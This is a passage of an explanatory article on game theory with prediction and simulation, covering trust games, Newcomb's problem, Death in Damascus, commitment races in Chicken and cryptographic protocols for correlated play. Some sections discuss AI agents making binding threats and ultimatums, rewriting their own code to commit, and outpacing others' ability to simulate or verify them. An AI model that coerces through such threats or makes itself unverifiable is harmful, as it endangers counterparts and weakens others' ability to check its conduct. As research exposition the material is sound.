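|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

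Alice prefers full trust to partial trust if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x).

Collecting the x terms gives 85x ≥ 75, so the robot has to cooperate at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. At that rate, Bob averages 29.4 from full trust. If he chose a lower rate, Alice would switch to partial trust, and he could get at most about 14.3 from a robot she would still trust after simulating it.

An 88% robot leaves Alice with an average profit of about 5.9 before the cost of simulation, so she has something to pay with. If simulation costs $2,000, the equilibrium works out as follows:

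- Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time.
- Alice simulates about 31% of the time, then fully trusts the 88% robot or walks out on the other one. The rest of the time, she partially trusts the robot without simulating it.

Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both do better than if Alice walked out, but she makes far less than the $17,600 she earned with pure-strategy simulation in the simpler game.

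Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 with full trust. If partial trust simply halved the full deal, so that she risked 50 to gain 10, she would prefer full trust at any cooperation rate above 83%, and Bob would again leave her with nothing.

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate. In another example, they get nothing unless they pick the same one of two projects, and each project then leads to a trust game. Without simulation, both players opt out at the start and get 1 each. But once they have picked the same project, Alice can get 9 or 10 by walking out, in which case Bob loses 99, so his robot has to cooperate often enough that trusting it gets her at least as much. She also learns from the simulation which project the robot will pick.

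### When cooperation needs a secret

The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues gives an example where pure-strategy simulation destroys cooperation. Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100. Bob keeps his share in an account with a four-letter password, which Alice can try to guess. A correct guess raises her payoff to 200 and lowers his to −10. A wrong guess sends her to jail, for a payoff of −999.

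There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess at a randomly chosen one would almost always fail, and Alice doesn't try. But if she can easily simulate Bob's exact choice, she can learn the password and take the money. Bob expects this and refuses to start the business.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that every password is equally likely, so the money is safe and the business can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the partial-trust game, along with an option for Bob not to play. Bob then chooses not to play under pure-strategy simulation, while mixed-strategy simulation leaves both players better off than no simulation, because Alice can learn how often the robot will cooperate without learning the password.

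It is hard in general to tell whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium better for both players than every existing one. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether simulation helps just one player, or raises the players' combined payoff, is also NP-hard.

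The proof starts with games for which it is already NP-hard to tell whether a good equilibrium exists. It then attaches a second game in which simulation always creates one. Simulation improves the combined game only if the original had no good equilibrium, so anyone who could quickly tell whether simulation helps could also quickly solve the original problem.

A computer can still find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table if the payoffs have no ties or other special patterns and pure-strategy simulation uses few resources.

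### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have studied a similar conflict between prediction and randomness in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a standard version, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

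Causal decision theory recommends the action expected to cause the best outcome. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, which adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that almost always find $1,000,000.

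Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem resembles a trust game with simulation. The predictor trusts the player by filling the box, and the player cooperates by leaving the $1,000. The main difference is that the predictor follows a fixed rule instead of pursuing its own payoff.

A player with a quantum random number generator can try the same trick as Bob. Suppose the predictor knows the player's probabilities but can't foresee the draw, and fills the box whenever the player is more likely to take only that box than both. A player who takes both boxes 49% of the time will always find the $1,000,000, and gets the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases. The average payoff is $1,000,490 and approaches $1,000,500 as the probability of taking both nears one half.

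Nozick had already guarded against this trick by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomize. The table compares average winnings under three rules.

| Predictor's rule | Always take one box | Take both 49% of the time | Always take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the box if taking one is more likely than not | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000 |
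| Leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes | $1,000,000 | $490 | $1,000 |
| Foresee the draw and act on its outcome | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $1,000 |

Randomizing gains the player $490 against one kind of predictor and loses $999,510 against another kind that punishes randomizing. A player unsure which kind it faces should randomize only if the chance of facing the second is below about 1 in 2,000.

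The predictor could make randomizing unprofitable without foreseeing the draw, by putting in $10,000 for each percentage point of the player's probability of taking one box. A player who takes both boxes 49% of the time would then find $510,000 and average $510,490, the same as if the predictor had foreseen every draw.

### Death in Damascus

A player gains by being unpredictable in Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a version in which Death tells a traveler in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will be in and must go to the city he predicted. If they meet, she dies. She values her life at $1,000.

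This is close to matching pennies, since Death wants to match the traveler's choice and she wants to differ. If Death predicts perfectly, the traveler dies whichever city she chooses. If she flips a coin to choose and Death can't foresee the result, she survives half the time, and her average payoff is $499.50. If the coin is only pseudorandom and Death can work out the result, she dies every time.

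Causal decision theory has trouble even without the coin. If the traveler is sure she will stay, she should expect Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but staying looks better once she is sure she will flee. On one account of how she should deliberate, she adjusts her confidence until the two options look equally good, at a 50.05% chance of staying. She then has to break the tie, and if Death can foresee how, she still dies.

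Randomness is less useful if the predictor responds to a player's belief instead of an action. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a player estimates the chance that a monkey is in the first of two boxes. The predictor foresees the estimate and sets the true chance to half of it, or to 100% if the estimate is zero, so every estimate is wrong. One comment on the post suggests using quantum randomness to choose the estimate. The predictor couldn't foresee that estimate, but it would carry no information about where the monkey is.

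### Whether to pay for the coin

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed used a coin to argue against causal decision theory. In his version of the problem, a merchant offers the traveler a coin toss for a small fee. Death can predict whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces the argument with a life worth 10. Let the fee be 0.1, and let p be the traveler's probability that Death is in Damascus. By the standard of causal decision theory, the options are worth:

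- 10p for going to Aleppo
- 10(1 − p) for staying in Damascus
- 4.9 for tossing the coin

At least one of the first two values is always 5 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the coin. Yet travelers who pay for it survive half the time, while those who choose a city themselves almost always die. Ahmed concludes that the theory is wrong.

Part of the difficulty is that decision theory usually gives no positive reason to randomize. Icard explains in *Why Be Random?* that a familiar picture of Bayesian decision theory permits a random choice only between options that look equally attractive. Even a small fee for using the coin makes it look worse to the merchant than choosing the better of the two cities.

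One reply is that the traveler doesn't need the merchant. She can randomize for free if her deliberation ends in a tie and Death can't foresee how she will break it. *Dicing with death*, a 2017 blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, separates four cases. The table gives the average payoffs the post initially assigns to followers of each theory, using the fee of 0.1.

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
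|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4.9 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the case where Death can foresee only the tie-break. The post argues that causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided there, because an undecided traveler is certain to die and any firm choice looks better. But every firm choice is unstable too. If she is sure she will go to one city, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will pay for the coin, going straight to a city looks better because it saves the fee. The theory may therefore recommend nothing at all. The post adds that paying for the coin comes out best if the unstable options are ranked anyway.

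Lu questions whether Ahmed's case makes sense. If Death predicts from the traveler's past behavior, it has no record of her in a situation like this. If Death simulates her reasoning, the simulation ends in the same tie. This objection is weak when the player is a deterministic program, because an opponent with a full copy of the program can also run the tie-break.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. In both cases, the kicker has a device that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, so the device helps by making that information useless. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker steps onto the field and then closes his eyes. Lu argues that the device is then pointless because it can't change the goalkeeper's decision, and that Ahmed's traveler is in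 the same position.

But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots even with his eyes closed, kickers who use the device will score about half the time, and those who don't will score about 1% of the time. Lu accepts that followers of causal decision theory would do badly in Ahmed's case, and blames the situation instead of the theory. The disagreement is over whether a choice should be judged by what it can still change or by how people who make it tend to fare.

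Soares and Levinstein agree with Ahmed. They argue that Death's prediction and the traveler's action both depend on her decision procedure, so she should ask what would happen if that procedure gave a different result. Death would be in Damascus if it told her to stay and in Aleppo if it told her to flee, so only the coin gives her a chance of escaping him.

Someone who writes a program before an opponent inspects it can avoid much of this dispute, because the program's design can still affect the prediction. Even causal decision theory would then recommend a program that flips an unpredictable coin against Death and one that reliably takes one box against Nozick's predictor.

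### Opponents who punish randomizing

An opponent can also take advantage of a player who won't randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a buyer who takes a box finds money only 25% of the time and loses 25 cents on average.

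Causal decision theory still recommends buying. At least one of the two boxes contains $3 whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer must assign at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. The buyer's expected value for that box is therefore at least $1.50.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she thinks he won't take. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. The seller could easily profit from the people in the experiments described earlier, because simple programs could predict their choices 64% to 70% of the time.

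The buyer could solve the problem by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. With $3 at stake, the buyer would then find money at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory, the coin toss is never strictly better than choosing the better-looking box, so some of its followers would not use the coin.

The seller can also watch for the coin and empty both boxes if the buyer tosses it. Randomizing then costs the buyer the full $1. A follower of causal decision theory avoids the coin and picks a box directly, but again loses money because the seller predicts the choice. The buyer can avoid both losses by not buying, an option that a player in matching pennies doesn't have.

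## Can cryptography stop a race to commit first?

Cryptography can stop the race if both players agree to choose in secret and neither can simulate the other. Secrecy alone does not prevent a collision if both players plan to stand firm. Players who want to avoid a collision can use a cryptographic protocol that draws both moves together at random, but they need to take extra care if one of them has much more computing power.

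The race arises in games like Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can yield or go straight. Each cell gives the player's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent yields | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Player goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player does best to yield if the opponent goes straight and to go straight if the opponent yields, so the game has two equilibria in which exactly one player yields. In a third equilibrium, both players randomize. If the opponent yields with probability y, yielding earns the player 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y on average, and going straight earns 5y. Both average 2.5 when y = ½.

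Predicting well can hurt a player in Chicken. If the opponent knows that the player will foresee its move, it can go straight. The player then has to yield and gets 1 instead of 2.5. Prediction does no harm if the opponent ignores it. Against an opponent that tosses a coin, a player who foresaw every toss would get 5 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 3.

### The race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general problem for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because, once the threat has been made, giving in is its better option. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other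 driver is then better off swerving.

An agent can respond only to commitments it knows about, so committing first means committing before learning of the other side's commitment, even if the other side committed earlier in time. An agent that thinks for a long time about its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to give in to. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought things through, and if both do so, they may crash.

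In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the AIs must divide $100, and one of them can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $33.33 to the AI that can use at most $50 and $66.67 to the other. If each insists on the solution it prefers, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as the bully.

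One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big.

### How a weaker player can win

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet describe a related advantage of weakness in repeated games between a player with unlimited reasoning and one that has to use a finite automaton. They show that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does best whichever automaton it faces. In some games, the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger one.

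In repeated Chicken, for example, the weaker player can use a machine with a single state that always goes straight. Once the stronger player has learned this, its best reply is to yield in every round. The stronger player then averages a payoff of 1, and the weaker player averages 5.

This doesn't work in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet show that in these games the stronger player can hold the weaker player's long-run average payoff down to what that player could have guaranteed itself.

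The theorem covers only automata that can get from any of their states to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that other automata might punish one early move forever, and the stronger player can't know in advance which move to avoid. Fortnow and Whang extend the result to all finite automata by giving the stronger player a grace period, so that its strategy only has to be the best available after some early rounds of learning.

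Learning how a weaker player's machine behaves can take a very long time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A machine with 41 states can defect until the other player makes a particular series of 40 moves, out of about a trillion possible series, and then start cooperating. Whatever method the stronger player uses, some machine of this kind will keep defecting for more than a trillion rounds. In matching pennies, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, because a predictable machine cannot reward or punish the other player.

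Fortnow and Whang also show that the stronger player's advantage in learning has limits. If the weaker player can use any polynomial-time program in the prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player no longer has a strategy that is best against every such program, even with a grace period. The blackmail argument relies on having such a strategy, so it applies most clearly to very simple opponents.

### Refusing to give in

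The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that the computationally weaker agent should win. An agent with more computing power can always use less of it, so Yudkowsky thinks a theory is flawed if extra power does harm in it. In 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that using less may not help. The opponent might reason the same way and hold back too, or it might distrust a stronger agent whose thinking it can't simulate. An agent known to lack the power doesn't have this problem.

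Yudkowsky's alternative is an agent that sometimes rejects a demand even when accepting would earn it more. Suppose two players have to divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. If $5 each is fair, the other can accept with a probability slightly below ⅚. Demanding $6 then earns slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than accepting the fair split.

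In Chicken, if 4 each is the fair outcome, the same idea means that the player always yields if the opponent yields, but yields with a probability just below ⅘ if the opponent goes straight. At 79%, going straight earns the opponent 3.95 on average, less than the 4 it would get by yielding. Against an opponent who goes straight, the player averages 0.79 instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding, so it loses little. The policy needs a coin that the opponent can't predict, because otherwise the opponent can go straight only when it foresees that the player will yield.

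The policy can deter only an opponent who foresees it and hasn't already committed. It also works only if the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair. An opponent could just as well commit to punishing any player whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to solve the underlying problem.

Refusing to give in to threats can be disastrous, as in a story that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Two people share an island, and one makes the other work by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. When the bomber forgets this one day and repeats the threat to get a coconut, the victim refuses and the bomb goes off.

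### Sealing both policies

If the problem is that players learn about each other's commitments too early, they could hide their policies until both have committed. Each player would send a cryptographic commitment to its policy and open it only after receiving the other player's commitment. If one player has more computing power, the weaker player needs a statistically hiding scheme and the stronger one needs a statistically binding scheme. They also need some way to enforce the policies, such as a program that controls both cars.

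If neither player can simulate the other, their choices are effectively simultaneous. A player who would have had to yield for a payoff of 1 can get 2.5 on average in the mixed equilibrium. But sealed policies can still clash, and both players go straight a quarter of the time there. Two AIs with different definitions of bullying could also seal their policies and discover the conflict only when neither can back down.

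Sealing fails if one side can reproduce the other's reasoning. A stronger player that can run the weaker player's program learns its policy before sealing its own. The stronger player is then like a driver who can see that the other driver will not yield.

The stronger player could choose not to look, but this helps only if the weaker player believes it. If the weaker player wrongly expects the stronger one to look, it will go straight and may crash into a stronger player who hasn't looked.

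A player can also open its own commitment early. If it has sealed "go straight", it wants the opponent to know before the opponent seals anything. The opponent therefore has to ignore all messages until it has committed, like a driver who puts on a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the other driver still has a steering wheel.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a similar blindfold for superintelligent AIs that can simulate each other. It argues that such agents have no need to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before simulating the other side and reading that side's commitment. An agent gains nothing by making itself as unresponsive as a rock if the others look only after they have committed too.

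Two agents might still make demands that overlap, so the proposal replaces the all-or-nothing crash with gradual penalties. Suppose each agent claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with a share of x percent, where

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so x = 47. An overlap of 2% costs them 6% of the pie. The same rule would leave each agent with only 20% if both claimed 60%, so large disagreements remain expensive.

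The second part of the penalty discourages extreme claims. Without it, an agent could claim 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone who claimed only 30%. If the other side claimed 51%, it would still get 49%, the most it could get from them with any claim.

The day after publishing the proposal, the author gave it a 75% chance of working. The main worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to influence it. Three days later, the author acknowledged a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that follows the proposal could add an exception for giving in to an opponent locked into an ultimatum, provided the opponent committed without foreseeing this exception.

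The exception saves the agent from pointless fights, and it seems to encourage nobody, since it excludes anyone who was counting on it. But if agents adopt it, those who lock themselves into ultimatums without thinking ahead will win, so the race may return. The author still thinks that gradual penalties might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Drawing compatible moves

Instead of choosing separately and hoping for the best, the players can have their moves drawn together. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, start from an idea of the game theorist Robert Aumann. A trusted mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability ⅓, and privately tells each player only its own move. Neither player can gain by disobeying:

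- A player told to go straight knows that the other was told to yield. Going straight earns 5, and yielding would earn 4.
- A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go straight. Yielding earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, and going straight would earn ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5.

This is called a correlated equilibrium. Each player averages (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3, or about 3.33, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. If the players tossed a public coin to decide who yields, each would average 3.

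The extra third of a point depends on secrecy. When both players are told to yield, either would go straight if it knew the other's instructions. The mediator also can't pick this outcome more than a third of the time. If it did, a player told to yield would think the other was probably yielding too, and would go straight.

Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with a protocol between two players, the Preparer and the Chooser. In Chicken, it works as follows:

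1. The Preparer puts the three pairs of moves in random order, encrypts every move separately, and sends the list.
2. The Chooser picks a pair at random. It scrambles the encryption of the Preparer's move so that the Preparer won't recognize it, and sends it back. Scrambling doesn't change the move or require the key.
3. The Preparer decrypts this message to learn its own move. It then reveals the Chooser's move in each of the three pairs, along with the random strings it used to encrypt them.
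4. The Chooser looks up the pair it picked, checks the encryption, and learns its own move.

The Preparer also has to prove that it made the list correctly, and the Chooser has to prove that its message came from the list. Both must do this without revealing their secrets. The whole exchange takes five messages.

Because the Preparer learns its move first, it might quit if it has to yield. The other player then punishes the Preparer by holding it to its minmax payoff. In Chicken, this means going straight, which leaves the Preparer with at most 1 instead of the 2.5 it could expect by continuing. The Preparer has reason to believe the threat, since going straight earns the other player 5 if the Preparer yields.

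In other games, punishing a quitter can also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat less believable. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, show that a protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats exactly when every instruction is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken passes this test, because the worst instruction is worth 2.5 and the worst equilibrium is worth 1. The paper also constructs infinitely many games with attractive correlated equilibria that fail the test.

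The protocol does not remove the incentive to commit first. It assumes that nothing the players say beforehand binds them. A player who commits to going straight before the draw can expect a payoff of 5 instead of 3.33, provided the other player sees the commitment and gives in. The protocol can therefore help only if both players give up this option or refuse to look at each other's commitments.

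### When one player is much stronger

The protocol relies on limited computing power. If both players had unlimited computing power and could only talk to each other, they could do no better than choose at random among the ordinary equilibria. A fair agreement in Chicken would then give each player at most 3.

If only one player can break the encryption, the outcome depends on which role that player has. Instead of picking a pair at random, a Chooser who can read the list can always pick the one in which it goes straight and the Preparer yields, so it gets 5 every time and the Preparer gets 1.

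The weaker player should therefore be the Chooser. The protocol hides the Chooser's move even from a Preparer with unlimited computing power, while the Preparer's move only has to stay hidden from the weaker player. The Preparer's proof must also be impossible to fake, however powerful the Preparer is. Otherwise the Preparer could replace the pair in which both yield with a second copy of the pair in which only the Chooser yields. The Chooser wouldn't notice in step 3, because its own moves would look the same.

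Alternatively, the players can toss a coin to decide who yields, and get an average payoff of 3 each. Once they know the result, obeying it is each player's best reply, so they have nothing left to hide. A player who quits during the toss can count as the loser. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives a protocol without empty threats for choosing randomly among Nash equilibria, provided no other random choice among them is better for both players. The coin toss in Chicken meets this condition. Hubáček and colleagues add that one-way functions are enough for these random choices, whereas replacing the mediator in every game requires oblivious transfer.

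A large difference in computing power also affects what counts as an equilibrium. In a computational Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time strategy. Gradwohl and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player picks a secret string and sends the output of a one-way permutation on it, and the other wins by naming the string. When both players have limited computing power, guessing at random is an equilibrium and the guesser almost always loses, but a guesser with unlimited power always wins.

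Even an opponent with limited computing power causes problems for the ordinary definition of equilibrium. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) considers a player who commits to a secret string and an opponent who tries to guess it. If the commitment fits only one string, trying a few possible openings is always slightly better than guessing blindly. With a large enough prize, that slight advantage is worth a lot on average, so random guessing is not even approximately an equilibrium.

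Their solution is the pseudo-Nash equilibrium, which compares a player's average results over a limited number of plays instead of its expected payoffs. Suppose a search finds the secret with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and the prize is 2¹²⁸. The expected gain is 1, but a player would almost certainly see no gain in a million plays, so this gain doesn't count under the definition. Psomas and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium in a game with unbreakable cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when the players use a real, secure scheme instead, provided that the scheme's security depends only on assumptions such as a problem being hard to solve.

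This result doesn't protect a player whose opponent can finish the search. That opponent would gain from breaking the scheme in nearly every play, so the player has to treat breaking it as one of the opponent's ordinary moves.

### Checking the other side's promises

If a weaker player shares its program, a stronger player can run it to see what it will do. The weaker player may not have enough computing power to run the stronger player's program. In that case, the weaker player can make strategic commitments that the stronger one believes, but it cannot verify the stronger player's promises. To account for this, the 2025 proposal includes a warning to agents not to use so much computation in deciding that others can no longer simulate them.

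In Chicken, this asymmetry favors the weaker player, who can prove that it will go straight. In a trust game, it can hurt both players. If a strong borrower can't show a weak lender that it will cooperate, the lender refuses to lend.

The stronger player could delegate its decision to a simple program that the weaker player can check. As with Bob's robot, the weaker player would still have to trust that this program really makes the decision.

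How the stronger player chose the program also matters. If it simulated the weaker player first, it may have picked whatever program would extract the most, such as one that always goes straight. In the discussion under *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, one reader argues that refusing such an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to create it. This deters the ultimatum only if whoever made that decision could foresee the refusal. A stronger player who can run the weaker one's program can foresee it, so the weaker player has a reason to make its refusal easy to find.
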